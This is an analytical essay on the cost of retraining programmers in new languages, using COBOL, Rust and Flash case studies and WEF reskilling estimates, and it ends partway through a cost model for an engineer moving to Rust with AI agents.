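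An older estimate is that programmers need six weeks to become proficient in an object-oriented language and six months to fully understand the method. Christian, in *Retraining Mainframers to Object Oriented Programming (OOP)*, quotes it from a 1999 article by Richard Johnson, Bill Hardgrave and Reed Doke, who cite a 1992 book by D. A. Taylor on planning object-oriented systems. The estimate therefore predates Java, which came out in 1995, and it may be a rule of thumb rather than a measurement. If it is roughly right, learning the language takes only about a quarter of the time, so an agent that supplied all the syntax would leave most of the learning still to do, at least for an engineer who has to design the system herself.

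Christian worked on retraining at a large US insurer and saw why the method takes longer. When COBOL programmers left the classroom and came under pressure, they went back to writing procedural code, now in Java. Another group didn't go back, after first working out for themselves where COBOL fell short, much like the students in *Old Dogs and New Tricks*. Christian also quotes a colleague from Bank of America who found that "our best COBOLers made the best Java programmers". These are recollections, but they suggest that an employer can't tell whether programmers have changed how they work just because they finished a course.

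### The claim that most programmers failed

Eugene Friedman, a vice president at Chase Manhattan Bank, told American Banker that he had seen studies in which two thirds to three quarters of programmers failed to move from COBOL to object-oriented languages. He didn't name the studies, and the article doesn't define failure, which could include both never finishing the course and writing clumsy C++ for a year.

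Friedman was much more hopeful about his own staff. Chase planned to try a tool that let programmers keep using COBOL while they learned object-oriented design, and expected up to three quarters of its 1,500 COBOL programmers, or 1,125 people, to make the change. At the failure rates he quoted, between 375 and 500 would succeed. He must have either expected the tool to more than double the success rate or doubted that the studies applied to Chase.

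Other predictions from the time were just as gloomy and no better supported. Sally Cusack, an analyst at International Data Corp., thought few procedural programmers would succeed in Java, and recommended combining consultants, new recruits and tools that connect old code to new systems. In 1991, Swiss Bank put hundreds of COBOL programmers on a complete overhaul of its systems in Smalltalk, and gave up after spending tens of millions of dollars. But replacing all of a bank's systems at once is risky even with programmers who know the language, so the failure is weak evidence about retraining.

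Ross and Zhang found little sign that experience was a handicap. They surveyed 56 students at the end of a C++ course, who were 30 years old on average and had never used an object-oriented language. Three of the 12 who already knew five or six languages said C++ had been harder to learn than other languages, compared with 29 of the 44 who knew fewer. The students judged their own difficulty, only about a third had relevant work experience, and people who dropped out presumably never saw the questionnaire. Still, knowing many languages seems to have helped, though this doesn't show that ten years in a single language would.

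Some COBOL programmers kept their jobs without moving to object-oriented programming. First Chicago, a bank with over 700 COBOL programmers, planned one career path for those who showed an aptitude for the new approach and another for those who would maintain the old systems or move into work such as operations management. Its technology chief doubted that the bank would ever have to lay off programmers. But a consultant who worked with several banks said that many programmers left rather than accept a slower career path, and that some went to sell real estate.

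### Google's engineers learning Rust

Google's *Rust fact vs. fiction* (2023) provides a better baseline for how long developers take to learn a language without AI. It draws on a survey of more than 1,000 Google developers, who reported how long they took to feel confident writing Rust. They had all written Rust for work in 2022, when the only widely used AI tools for programming were completion tools. Most had come from C, C++, Python, Java, Go or Dart, and about 13% already knew some Rust.

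| Time until confident in Rust | Share of respondents |
| --- | --- |
| 2–3 weeks | 27% |
| 1–2 months | 39.8% |
| 3–4 months | 15.6% |
| More than 4 months | 9% |
| Still learning | 8.6% |

Respondents took longer to feel as productive in Rust as in their other languages than to feel confident in it. A third felt as productive within two months and just over half within four, while the rest needed longer or had not got there yet. An employer that used the two-month figure for confidence as its ramp-up time would underestimate the cost of the slower months that follow.

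Google found no sign that Rust took longer to learn than other languages, but its survey probably understates how hard the language is to learn. Every respondent had committed Rust code, so the survey would miss engineers who tried Rust and gave up. Google acknowledges that the group included more enthusiastic early adopters than it would like. The respondents also rated themselves, which can be unreliable, as developers in METR's 2025 trial badly misjudged their own speed.

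More than 500 Google engineers also took the company's Rust course, and participants said three months later that they could write and review Rust (Google, 2023). This is encouraging because review matters most when agents write the code, but the results are self-reported, and Google does not report how many faults the engineers found.

*The many journeys of learning Rust* (LeVasseur, 2026), which draws on interviews by a group within the Rust project, reports that people often wrote Java or C++ patterns in Rust for months or even years before their code became idiomatic. A researcher at a car manufacturer saw a colleague who had hardly programmed before do well in Rust, while senior people struggled to unlearn old habits. The group found its volunteers through Rust channels, so it interviewed few people who had given up on the language, whom LeVasseur calls "silent attrition".

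Companies that moved whole teams to Rust described much the same plan. They gave everyone a course or the standard textbook and exercises, started them on low-risk tasks, and set up an internal channel for questions. Experienced Rust programmers also advised newcomers to copy values freely at first and worry about speed later. The payments engineer would need to be careful with that advice, because when she copied her list of refunds, her program ran but printed the wrong list.

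LeVasseur also describes a company that spent about two years looking for someone to match its one C++ expert. It finally hired people who knew no Rust, trained them in it, and connected their new code to the C++ system. Retraining may therefore be quicker than hiring, even when it takes most of a year, because employers sometimes can't find anyone already trained.

### The end of Adobe Flash

In the COBOL and Rust cases, an employer decided to retrain its staff. When the market for Flash skills disappeared, nobody was responsible for retraining the programmers who had them. On 29 April 2010 Steve Jobs, then Apple's chief executive, published an open letter announcing that Apple would no longer support Flash on its phones and tablets. Horton and Tambe (2020), in *The Death of a Technical Skill*, studied what happened next on a large online marketplace for freelance work.

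To work in Flash, a developer had to learn its programming language, ActionScript, as well as Adobe's design tools. Horton and Tambe estimate that this took months or years even for someone who already knew how to program. Four months after the letter, the Wall Street Journal reported that demand for Flash workers was rising, but by 2015 the number of openings on the marketplace that required Flash had fallen by more than 80%.

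Hourly pay for Flash developers held steady even though little Flash work was left to compete for. The average number of applications for each Flash job stayed about the same, and employers were no more likely to fill their openings. Among the developers who remained, Flash work per person rose from about 40 hours a month to nearly 60.

Average pay could have stayed steady even if individual developers lost pay, for instance if the lowest-paid developers had left. Horton and Tambe therefore followed 1,397 freelancers who had done Flash work before the letter and compared them with 1,342 other IT freelancers, matched by time on the platform, average pay, hours, earnings and number of job applications. If a Flash developer's pay rose from $20 to $22 an hour after the letter while a matched PHP developer's rose from $20 to $23, the estimated effect of the letter would be a loss of $1 an hour.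 The two groups had followed similar trends before the letter, which makes the comparison more credible.

The estimates cover all of a freelancer's work on the platform, not just Flash jobs.

| Outcome after the letter | Anyone with Flash experience | Someone who had done only Flash |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hourly pay | No clear change | No clear change |
| Hours worked | About 10% fewer | About 20% fewer |
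| Job applications sent | Little change | About 10% more |
| Similarity of those jobs to past work | Lower | Lower still |

The last row shows how closely the skills a job required matched the skills in a freelancer's earlier jobs. If half of her past work had been in Flash, applying for a job that required only Flash would score 0.5, and a job that required only skills she had never used would score 0. Flash developers' scores fell more than the matched group's, so they had shifted more toward jobs unlike their earlier work.

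*The Case for Technological Reskilling* (MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, 2020) contrasts the Flash result with studies of displaced workers, who lost established jobs in mass layoffs or plant closures and whose earnings then fell by about 15% or more. The contrast is weaker than it looks, because if hourly pay stays the same and hours fall by 10 to 20%, income from the platform falls by the same percentage. The estimates for hours are imprecise, and developers may have found work elsewhere, but Horton and Tambe saw no sign of the gap closing over the two years they tracked in detail.

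The median developer in this study had spent only about 13% of her hours on Flash, so the right-hand column of the table extrapolates from people who mostly did other work. An engineer who has written only Python for ten years would have to change more than most of these developers did.

### Why pay held up

Horton and Tambe explain the steady pay by what workers expected to gain from a job besides money. A freelancer who takes a Flash project also gets better at Flash, which is valuable only if she can sell the skill later. The published version of *The Death of a Technical Skill* describes this benefit as a form of non-wage pay that suddenly lost value, so a Flash job at the same hourly rate was worth less to workers than before.

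They show how this works in a model with two periods. A beginner in any skill produces a fraction $y$ of what an experienced worker does, and values later pay at a fraction $\beta$ of present pay. Flash will disappear after the first period. A newcomer will still choose it only if the rate for experienced Flash workers, $w_F$, exceeds the rate in another skill, $w_O$, by enough:

$$\frac{w_F}{w_O} = 1 + \beta\,\frac{1-y}{y}$$

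Suppose experienced workers in the other skill earn $25 an hour and beginners produce 80% as much, so they earn $20. A newcomer who starts in that skill earns $20 now and $25 later. If she starts in Flash, she will have to begin again in the next period and earn only $20, a loss of $5. With a $\beta$ of 0.9, that loss is worth $4.50 to her now, so Flash must pay her at least $24.50 to start, rather than $20. By the formula, the Flash rate has to be 22.5% above the rate for the other skill.

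An experienced Flash worker with only one period left before retirement could earn $20 as a beginner in the other skill, so she will stay in Flash for anything above that, even though she used to earn $25. If employers need some newcomers to finish the remaining Flash work, they have to pay more. If demand falls so far that the experienced workers can do it all, pay can drop to what they would earn as beginners in the other skill.

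In this model, pay either rises or falls sharply, so it doesn't predict the flat pay that Horton and Tambe observed. They consider the first case closer to what happened, because newcomers kept arriving after the letter. A fall of 80% seems too large for that case, but it was spread over five years, so demand may never have fallen much faster than people left.

The timing is stronger evidence for their explanation than the model's exact predictions are. The number of people leaving Flash peaked about five months after the letter, when openings were still plentiful. Developers who waited until they ran out of work would have left later. However, the letter was an unusually clear and public warning, and an engineer whose language is slowly falling out of use may not get one.

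Another possible explanation is that Flash developers were just as productive in other skills and lost nothing by switching. Horton and Tambe tested this by comparing how experience affected pay. Flash experience raised pay in other work about two thirds as much as experience in that work did, though the difference could be due to chance. Taken at face value, the estimates suggest that much of an experienced developer's skill carried over, but not all of it.

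### Older workers and narrow specialists

Outcomes differed by age, which the averages don't show. Horton and Tambe divided the Flash developers into three equal groups by years since finishing school, and compared each group with matched freelancers of similar age. The oldest third lost both pay and hours. The youngest third may have gained slightly in both, but they also had to apply for more jobs.

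Developers' bids suggest one reason. After the letter, developers in the younger and middle groups asked for more money for Flash projects than for other work, as the model predicts for people who want to build a skill with a future. Older developers asked for about the same for both. With fewer working years left, they had less to gain from learning something new and less reason to turn down Flash work. They had probably also built up more Flash experience, so the study can't separate the effect of age from that of having more experience to lose.

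Flash developers who listed mostly Adobe products as skills kept their hourly pay but lost hours compared with other Flash developers. Those who knew HTML5, one of the technologies that replaced Flash, worked more hours, and those who knew C++ or Java earned more per hour. The marketplace recorded only which skills developers claimed, not how well they knew them, and people who know C++ may be stronger programmers in general.

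If the pattern holds generally, the payments engineer would be safer with some working knowledge of a second language before her employer drops Python. An employer can see in advance who has worked in a single family of tools, and could give those people the longest notice and the most practice instead of sending everyone on the same course.

In a summary for managers, Horton and Tambe (2025) suggest matching older workers with old technologies, because older workers are less concerned about a skill's poor prospects. This would suit an employer that has to keep an old system running, and First Chicago planned something similar for its COBOL programmers. But it is risky for the workers, since the oldest Flash developers were the ones who lost pay and hours.

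The size of that risk depends on how quickly the technology disappears. COBOL never collapsed as Flash did. eWeek's *From the Dustbin, Cobol Rises* described employers in 2001 turning to retired programmers because other COBOL programmers had become hard to find. A pension fund for public schools in St. Louis hired a contractor with 25 years of COBOL experience, and its technology director said he would have employed the contractor permanently if the budget had allowed. A COBOL programmer who had refused to retrain in 1994 could therefore still have been in demand seven years later.

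*From Mainframes to Machine Learning* (Agrawal, Kim and Tambe, 2026) compares job postings with workers' résumés and finds a similar pattern across many technologies. The gap between the skills firms want and the skills workers have is wide when a technology is new, narrows as people learn it, and widens again as it ages. Firms that put off retraining may therefore face a shortage of the old skill as well, unless AI agents can maintain the old code.

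### How former Flash developers retrained

Horton and Tambe also surveyed 186 former Flash developers in summer 2017. About 65% had switched mostly or entirely to other technologies, and 90% had cut back on Flash to some extent. Around half reported a large fall in their hours of Flash work, and about 30% reported a large fall in their Flash pay. The reported fall in pay fits poorly with the marketplace data, which showed no fall in hourly pay. Some respondents may have meant total income rather than the hourly rate.

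More than 60% said learning new skills was important to how they adapted, compared with about 35% for using skills they already had. They learned mainly by doing paid projects and reading online forums. They rated books, online courses and unpaid projects as moderately useful, and classroom teaching as the least useful.

Getting the first paid project in an unfamiliar technology was difficult because clients wanted experience. On average, respondents started bidding for such work when they felt about 66% proficient, and they cut their usual price by about 40%. Several said they began with simple projects and moved on to harder ones as they improved.

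In effect, these developers paid for their own retraining through lower rates. The payments engineer's salary doesn't fall by 40% when she starts writing Rust, so her employer pays for her slower work. We can therefore learn little about a company's retraining costs from how smoothly the Flash market adjusted. The adjustment does suggest that simple, real tasks in the new language teach more than a long course, which the companies that moved to Rust also found.

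The survey covers only people who were still active on the marketplace seven years after the letter, and 43% of those invited took part. It excludes developers who had left programming altogether, so it describes how people retrained successfully but can't show how many failed.

### How fast technical skills age

Flash was an extreme case, but programmers' skills go out of date faster than most people's. Deming and Noray (2020), in *Earnings Dynamics, Changing Job Skills, and STEM Careers*, compared about 22.7 million US job advertisements from 2007 and 2019. They counted a skill as new if at least 1,000 advertisements asked for it in 2019 and it had been absent or at least 20 times rarer in 2007. They counted a skill as obsolete if at least 1,000 advertisements asked for it in 2007 and by 2019 it had disappeared or become at most a fifth as common.

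By this definition, 47% of computer and mathematical job advertisements in 2019 listed at least one new skill, compared with 29% of all job advertisements and less than 20% of those in education or law. About 16% of the computer and mathematical advertisements from 2007 listed a skill that was obsolete by 2019. The obsolete skills included Flash and ActionScript, while Python was one of the fastest-growing software skills.

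Employers asked for a new skill in about 41% of computing and engineering job advertisements, whether the job was for a beginner or required at least 12 years of experience. In other occupations, the share fell from 29% for entry-level jobs to 24% for jobs that required four or more years. An engineer changing jobs in 2019 would often have needed a skill that employers rarely asked for when she started. But an advertisement doesn't show how hard a skill is to learn, and some of the new skills, such as social media, take much less effort than a programming language.

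Deming and Noray use a simple formula to show what this does to pay. A worker's earnings in year $t$ of a career are

$$w\,[H + (t-1)a]\,(1-\Delta)^{t-1}$$

where $w$ is the rate of pay, $H$ is what she learned at school, $a$ is how much she learns each year at work, and $\Delta$ is the share of tasks that are new each year. Suppose $H$ is 10 and $a$ is 1. After ten years, her skills would have doubled from 10 to 20 if nothing had gone out of date. If 2% of tasks change each year, she keeps about 82% of that, and her pay has risen by 63%. If 6% change, she keeps about 54%, and her pay has risen by only 8%.

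Actual earnings fit this pattern, though less strongly. Graduates in computer science and engineering earned about 45% more than graduates in most other subjects early in their careers, but 33% more by the age of 50. Their pay still rose with age, but more slowly than that of those other graduates. The published decline is much smaller than the one in an earlier paper by Deming and Noray, *STEM Careers and the Changing Skill Requirements of Work*, which reported that the return to applied science and technology degrees fell by more than half in the first ten years of work.

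The decline seems to come from the jobs rather than the degrees. The advantage grew with age for computer science and engineering graduates who worked in other fields, while it shrank from nearly 40% to 20% within a decade for people with other degrees who worked in computing or engineering. Deming and Noray also found that the most able people left technical careers sooner, perhaps because what they learned elsewhere stayed useful longer. That adds to the cost of retraining, since a company may lose the engineers who would have learned the new language fastest.

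These figures compare people of different ages between 2009 and 2017 instead of following the same people through their careers. A 50-year-old computer scientist in the data studied in the 1980s, when the subject was different. The comparison also can't separate the effect of obsolete skills from other causes of slower pay growth, such as fewer opportunities for promotion.

### When several skills lose demand at once

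Flash developers could move to other work. Horton and Tambe's model assumes that the market for the skill developers switch to is so large that people arriving from Flash don't lower its pay. That was reasonable in 2010, when fewer than 2,000 freelancers on the platform had earned money from Flash and more than 250,000 had applied for work of some kind. Web development was growing too, so a developer could replace ActionScript with HTML5 or PHP.

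AI could make that assumption false. A coding agent that writes Python can also write Java, PHP and Rust, so demand for people who write code by hand may fall in all these languages at once. Suppose a beginner in another language earned $15 an hour instead of $20. An experienced developer would then stay in her old language for anything above $15, because switching would pay less. Horton and Tambe note that Flash developers had many related skills they could move to, and that workers with fewer alternatives might find it harder to adjust.

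There are early signs of this among freelancers. UX Tigers reports a study by Siddiq and Zhang of 49,610 freelancers and 2.26 million contracts completed between January 2021 and March 2026. In the categories of work most exposed to AI, clients began to give less weight to evidence of skill and more to price. If that holds for programming, learning another language would do less to protect a freelancer's income than it did for Flash developers. However, the study covered many kinds of work, and a client hiring for a small job cares less about experience than a company that depends on its payment system.

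Agents also make it easier to switch languages. If an agent let a beginner produce 95% as much as an experienced engineer, instead of 80%, an experienced engineer who started again in a new language would lose only 5% of her output. But an experienced engineer would then earn only about 5% more than a beginner, instead of 25% more. Retraining would become cheap for the employer, and the engineer would lose most of the extra pay her experience in a language used to earn.

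Flash developers learned by starting with simple projects at a discount. That may be harder to repeat, because simple projects are the ones a client can now most easily give to an agent. LeVasseur describes one employer where AI has instead helped beginners. It hires 20 to 25 school leavers in a developing country and trains them as Rust programmers, and AI fills gaps that the founder thinks would once have taken years of experience to close. LeVasseur cautions that this comes from a single interview, and that nobody knows how long these programmers stay or what they can maintain on their own.

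Unlike a Flash freelancer, the payments engineer has an employer with a reason to pay for her retraining. But if agents let the company run the system with half as many people, learning Rust won't keep all of its current engineers employed.

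## How the cost of retraining large workforces has been estimated

Home Depot's COBOL programmers took about four months to become productive in Java, but an employer or government retraining thousands of people needs an estimate in money. Some estimates multiply the price of a course by the number of workers. Others compare retraining with hiring someone new, or add up the output lost while workers learn. The published figures work out to between about $300 and $24,800 per person, mainly because they count different things.

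### A course price multiplied by the number of workers

The World Economic Forum's *Towards a Reskilling Revolution* (2019), written with the consultancy BCG, contains a widely quoted estimate of the cost of retraining US workers whose jobs were expected to disappear by 2026. Retraining all 1.37 million of them for growing occupations would cost $34 billion, or about $24,800 each.

To find each worker a new occupation, the researchers compared 958 occupations using job advertisements and O*NET, a US database of the knowledge, skills and abilities that jobs require. The new occupation had to be similar to the old one, pay at least as much, and not be shrinking. The researchers then estimated training time from the gap in knowledge and skills between the two occupations, assuming that people from occupations requiring high ability learn faster and that learning one skill partly closes the gap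 in related ones.

The World Economic Forum priced training at $90 per person per day. This is the average of the cost of a place at a public two-year college and the cost per person of an instructor and room for a group of about 12. With 170 days of classes a year, a year of training costs $15,300, so the Forum's figure of $24,800 per person would pay for about 276 days, or a little over one and a half years. The Forum doesn't itemise the $24,800, but it appears to cover only courses.

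If the $34 billion excludes lost output, it leaves out most of what an employer would pay. The researchers assume that workers lose half their output on average while they retrain. For a worker who earns $50,000 a year, the lost output comes to about $40,500 over 1.62 years, which raises the total per worker from $24,800 to about $65,300.

Costs also vary widely around the average. The World Economic Forum's *Who Pays for the Reskilling Revolution?* (2019) estimates that employers could profitably retrain 25% of the workers for $4.7 billion, or about $13,700 each. Governments could recover the cost of retraining 77% for $19.9 billion, or about $18,900 each. Retraining another 18% would cost more than either employers or governments could recover, and the last 5% had no suitable job to move to. If these totals are comparable, the 18% account for the remaining $14.1 billion, or roughly $56,000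 each. This estimate is rough because the model may match the same worker with different jobs in different calculations.

The World Economic Forum also said that the government would probably pay 86% of the $34 billion, or about $29 billion, which is what remains after subtracting the employers' $4.7 billion. This is well above the $19.9 billion that the government could expect to recover, so it includes spending on people whose retraining would lose money.

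The estimate doesn't account for people who start training and don't finish. If a fifth dropped out near the end, the cost of each successful change would rise from $24,800 to $31,000. The reported failure rates for COBOL programmers retraining in the 1990s were mostly hearsay, but all were above zero.

### Retraining compared with replacement

Employers can also replace their programmers with people who already know the new technology. Gartner, a research firm, compared the cost of retraining COBOL programmers with that of hiring Java programmers. *Retrain vs New Hire* (neilp, 2000), a post to a mailing list for programmers, pointed readers to an InfoWorld article about flaws in the comparison. The post warned readers that a boss who read only Gartner's report might replace them with someone who knew Java.

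The World Economic Forum published the assumptions behind its comparison of retraining and replacing workers, so anyone can rework it. An employer that retrains a worker pays for the courses and loses half her output while she takes them. Afterwards, the employer keeps half of the increase in her output, and she receives the other half as higher pay. An employer that replaces her pays 1.7 weeks of severance (about 3% of her annual wage) and $4,425 in hiring costs, and the new worker produces half the normal output for the first few months. The model measures output by the average wage in an occupation.

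Suppose a worker earns $50,000 and could move to a job that pays $70,000 after a year of training. The table assumes that a new hire needs three months to reach full output and, as in the model, that workers stay for 4.2 years after training. It does not apply the model's 2% discount rate.

| | Retrain her | Replace her |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Courses | −$15,300 | – |
| Lost output | −$25,000 | −$8,750 |
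| Severance and hiring | – | −$5,925 |
| Employer's share of her higher output | +$42,000 | – |
| Balance | +$1,700 | −$14,675 |

Retraining her leaves the employer about $16,400 better off than replacing her. But if she needed two years of training, the employer would lose $38,600 by retraining her and $14,675 by replacing her. The two options are financially equal at about 1.4 years of training. This helps explain why employers could profitably retrain only a quarter of the workers. If courses cost 30% less and took 30% less time, the share would rise to 45%.

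The result also depends heavily on the pay rise. One of the most profitable moves is from purchasing agent to purchasing manager, which raises pay by $53,000 a year. The model assumes the employer would keep $26,500 of that each year, or about $111,000 over 4.2 years. But someone who has just finished a course probably won't be worth as much as the average purchasing manager, who has had years of practice. The number of purchasing manager jobs was also expected to grow by only 4,100, while the number of purchasing agents was expected to fall by 17,300.

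If a worker's pay stays the same, the only benefit of retraining in the model is avoiding the cost of a replacement. In the example, a year of training for another $50,000 job would cost the employer $40,300, while replacing the worker would cost about $12,200. Retraining would be cheaper only if it took less than about 51 days of classes. The payments engineer's salary may not rise when she learns Rust, but the company still needs someone to run its payment system.

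The model accounts for her knowledge of that system only through the few months in which her replacement works at half output. In the example with two years of training, retraining would break even if the replacement took about 11 months to reach full output instead of three. A delay that long seems possible in a large code base with little documentation. The model also assumes that the employer can find a replacement immediately, but one company in LeVasseur's interviews searched for a C++ expert for two years.

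On the other hand, the model assumes that people reach full output as soon as their courses end, which favors retraining. Google's Rust developers, who were already experienced programmers, took longer to feel productive than to feel confident. The severance figure is also specific to the United States, and retraining compares better where dismissing people costs more.

### What a government gets back

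A government can recover its spending on retraining through higher tax revenue and lower benefit payments. The World Economic Forum compares a worker who retrains with one who stays unemployed for a time and then takes a lower-paid job. Benefits average $391 a week. Its assumptions include an average of 25 weeks to find a job, a maximum of 99 weeks of benefits, and a wage 30% below the old one for someone who has been out of work that long.

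Twenty-five weeks of benefits cost $9,775, while 99 weeks cost about $38,700. If retraining saved the government all 99 weeks of benefits, the savings would more than cover an average course without any extra tax revenue. If it saved only 25 weeks, the government would need about $15,000 in extra tax revenue to break even. The finding that retraining 77% of workers would pay for itself therefore depends on what would have happened to them without it. Some would have found decent jobs anyway, and the government would get little back from retraining them.

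None of these estimates comes from following people who had retrained. The model assigns each retrained worker the average wage of the new occupation, but in a real programme some people would finish the course and never find such a job. To measure the benefit, researchers would have to compare trainees' later earnings with those of similar people who didn't train. The World Economic Forum notes that very few independent studies have examined the costs and benefits of retraining.

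### Output lost while learning

Economists can study the cost of learning from the records of nineteenth-century textile mills, without relying on course prices. *More Machines or Better Machines?* (Bessen, 2008) uses monthly payroll records from a weaving room with 144 power looms in Lowell, Massachusetts. The records run from 1833 to 1855 and show how much cloth each weaver produced.

A loom stopped producing cloth when a thread broke or the yarn ran out, and the weaver had to notice the problem, fix it and restart the loom. Beginners did this slowly and caused more stoppages. Bessen writes that a new weaver might keep a loom running only 20% of the time, and uses 75% in an example of normal running. New weavers improved over six months or more, quickly at first and then more slowly.

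This pattern makes it possible to add up the lost output. If a beginner starts at a share $p$ of full output, and the gap shrinks at a constant rate $r$ per month, the total loss in months of full output is

$$L = \frac{1-p}{r}$$

A weaver whose running time starts at 20% and rises to 75% begins at about 27% of full output. If the gap halves every month ($r$ is about 0.69), she loses about 1.1 months of output in total and is within about 1% of full output after six months. If she instead improved by the same amount each month and reached full output in six months, she would lose 2.2 months of output. Ramp-up time alone is a poor measure of cost, because two people who both take six months can lose very different amounts.

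In 1842, the Lowell mills gave experienced weavers three looms each instead of two. The weavers couldn't keep up at first, so the mills ran the looms about 15% slower. The looms took about a year and a half to return to their old speed and roughly their old output. If output per loom recovered steadily over those 18 months, the mills lost about 1.35 months of production.

This is a loss only relative to what weavers could produce with three looms once they had learned to manage them. Three looms at 85% of their old output still produce 27% more cloth than two looms at full output, so each weaver produced more than before from the start. Similarly, an engineer who starts using Rust and an agent at the same time may deliver more than she did in Python by hand, but much less than she will a year later.

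The investment was worthwhile for the mill. Between 1835 and 1855, looms per weaver rose from 1.8 to 3.4 while output per loom stayed almost the same, so a weaver produced about 13 yards of cloth an hour instead of 7. The mill used the same looms throughout, and Bessen found that technical improvements could explain only a small part of the increase. Most of it came from weavers learning to handle more looms.

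An employer benefits from retraining only if people stay. Bessen (2003), in *Technology and Learning by Factory Workers*, describes the weavers before 1842 as temporary workers, mostly literate farm girls. The mills then hired more local people, including Irish immigrants and people who couldn't read. Literate workers learned the new technology faster, but local workers stayed longer. If a worker loses 1.6 months of output while learning, that is 13% of the output of someone who stays a year but 4% for someone who stays three. The fastest learner may therefore not be the best person to retrain.

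*Was Mechanization De-Skilling?* (Bessen, 2011) reports that weavers' skills increased as machines took over more of their tasks, because skill became more valuable in the tasks that remained. Training also took longer for weavers who started with three or four looms than for those who had started with two. If the same is true of programming, agents could shorten the time an engineer spends learning to write Rust but lengthen the time she spends learning to supervise several agents at once.

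The mill's records leave out the time experienced weavers spent teaching beginners. The work they cover is also unusually easy to count, because a yard of coarse cloth is much the same whoever weaves it. An engineer who delivers as many features as before may still leave more faults for her colleagues to find. Weavers on piece rates also bore part of the cost of their slow months, as the Flash freelancers did but salaried engineers do not.

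### A new version of COBOL for the US government

In the early 1980s, the US government, which wrote more than half of its software in COBOL, considered adopting a revised version of the language. Fiorello and Cugini (1983), in *Cost-Benefit Impact Study on the Adoption of the Draft Proposed Revised X3.23*, estimated that this change of programming language would bring $90.2 million in benefits over ten years and cost $17.9 million.

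They calculated the benefits from programmers' time. The government employed about 118,000 programmers at an average of $27,800 a year. Half worked on COBOL, 40% of those wrote new programs, and they spent about 20% of their time coding. Fiorello and Cugini assumed that the new features would save 5% of that coding time. If everyone used them, the saving would be

$$118{,}000 \times \$27{,}800 \times 0.5 \times 0.4 \times 0.2 \times 0.05 \approx \$6.56 \text{ million a year}$$

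They expected use of the new version to start at 10% in the first year and rise by ten percentage points a year. Over a decade, that equals five and a half years of full use and gives $36.1 million. The remaining $54.1 million comes from a 1% saving on maintaining existing programs. Both percentages are cautious guesses, and raising the second from 1% to 2% would add another $54 million.

The $17.9 million was for changing old programs that wouldn't work under the new version. The researchers analysed 1,068 programs from 11 agencies and found that about 80% used at least one feature that was due to change. The share fell to about 40% when they left out one command that most suppliers' versions already handled in the new way. They expected agencies to convert about 70% of existing code, mostly during maintenance they would be doing anyway. The estimate works out at roughly 7 or 8 cents a line.

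The $17.9 million excludes training, which Fiorello and Cugini expected to cost something but didn't estimate. They reasoned that courses and classrooms would cost the same for either version, and that programmers took a course whenever they started a new job. About a fifth changed jobs each year, so many would learn the new version without extra training. The only additional cost would be the working time of those who had to take a course earlier than planned. They thought this cost would almost certainly be at most about a tenth as large as the costs and benefits they had calculated.

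By their own figures, a programmer's working day cost about $130, so one extra day of training for each of the 59,000 COBOL programmers would have cost $7.7 million. A tenth of the $17.9 million conversion cost would have paid for less than two hours each. A little over two days each would have cost as much as converting the programs, and nine and a half days would have cancelled the whole net benefit of $72.3 million.

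Two hours may have been enough for a programmer who already knew COBOL and needed only a few new commands, but learning Rust would take far longer. When programmers switch to a different language, the item that the federal study did not price could be the largest cost.

The officials interviewed for the study also said changing the source code was one of the easier parts of moving to a new system. They had more trouble with data and with the instructions that told the computer how to run each program. Most named poor documentation as their biggest problem. One described this problem as the "portability of programs between programmers". Even a newcomer who knew COBOL perfectly would have had to work out what the old programs were for.

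### The figures per person

The amounts below are in US dollars from the year of each study and are not adjusted for inflation. All but the first are totals divided by the number of people.

| Estimate | Year | Per person | What it counts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| World Economic Forum, all displaced workers with a job to move to | 2019 | $24,800 | Apparently courses only |
| World Economic Forum, those a government could profitably retrain | 2019 | about $18,900 | Apparently courses only |
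| World Economic Forum, those an employer could profitably retrain | 2019 | about $13,700 | Apparently courses only |
| Fiorello and Cugini, federal COBOL programmers | 1983 | about $300 over ten years | Converting old programs, without training |

The loss in the Lowell records is measured in cloth rather than dollars. In the example above, it was about one month's output for a new weaver.

The first three figures are too high for most engineers who keep their jobs, because they are for people who change occupation, such as a purchasing agent who becomes a financial examiner. The payments engineer can still use what she knows about refunds and testing. Few employers would send an experienced programmer to classes for a year and a half to learn another language, and two thirds of Google's developers felt confident in Rust within two months.

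The World Economic Forum similarly distinguishes reskilling, which prepares people for a completely new role, from upskilling, which helps them stay in their current one. The $34 billion covers only reskilling. The method used to calculate it can't estimate the cost of switching from Python to Rust, because work in either language counts as the same occupation, so the model would show no skills gap and therefore no cost.

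Course budgets, by contrast, leave out most of the cost. A ten-day Rust course at $90 a day costs $900. If the engineer earns $50,000 a year and her output is a quarter lower for the next four months, her employer loses the equivalent of a month's work, worth about $4,200. Her salary for the ten days of classes adds roughly $1,900. The course fee would then be about an eighth of the total, before counting the time colleagues spend answering her questions and reviewing her code.

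Employers' public commitments often give even less detail than a budget. By January 2019, companies had pledged to train more than 17 million people through a World Economic Forum programme, and 6.4 million had completed training. The announcement gives no cost or number of hours, so the total could include both people taking a two-hour online course and people retraining for a year.

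## A worked estimate for a software workforce

An employer can estimate the cost of moving its workforce to a new language by pricing the change for one engineer and multiplying by the number of engineers. The payments engineer could learn Rust without AI, delegate all of her Rust to an agent, or delegate and also learn the language. Few of the figures needed to price these options come from measurements, so the accuracy of the totals depends on the assumptions used.

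### The formula and its inputs

The cost per engineer, $C$, is

$$C = I + L + \sum_{m=1}^{M}(1-q_m)\,w + R + A$$

$I$ is the price of instruction, and $L$ is the engineer's pay for hours spent learning instead of working. The sum is the cost of slower work. In month $m$ she produces a share $q_m$ of her normal output, but the employer still pays the full monthly amount, $w$. $R$ is the cost of extra review and repair, including colleagues' time, and $A$ is the cost of the extra AI use caused by the change of language.

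| Input | Value | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pay and overheads | $200,000 a year ($16,667 a month, $100 an hour) | Assumption, close to published pay |
| Ramp-up without AI | From 40% to 100% of normal output over nine months | Nine months is Home Depot's average for Java; 40% is an assumption |
| Ramp-up with an agent | From 80% to 100% over three months | Assumption |
| Course | 80 hours and $3,000 in fees | Assumption |
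| Review by a colleague who knows Rust | 5% of the colleague's time for nine months | Assumption |
| Practice without AI | 10% of her time for nine months | Assumption |
| Added AI use | $0 | Assumption |

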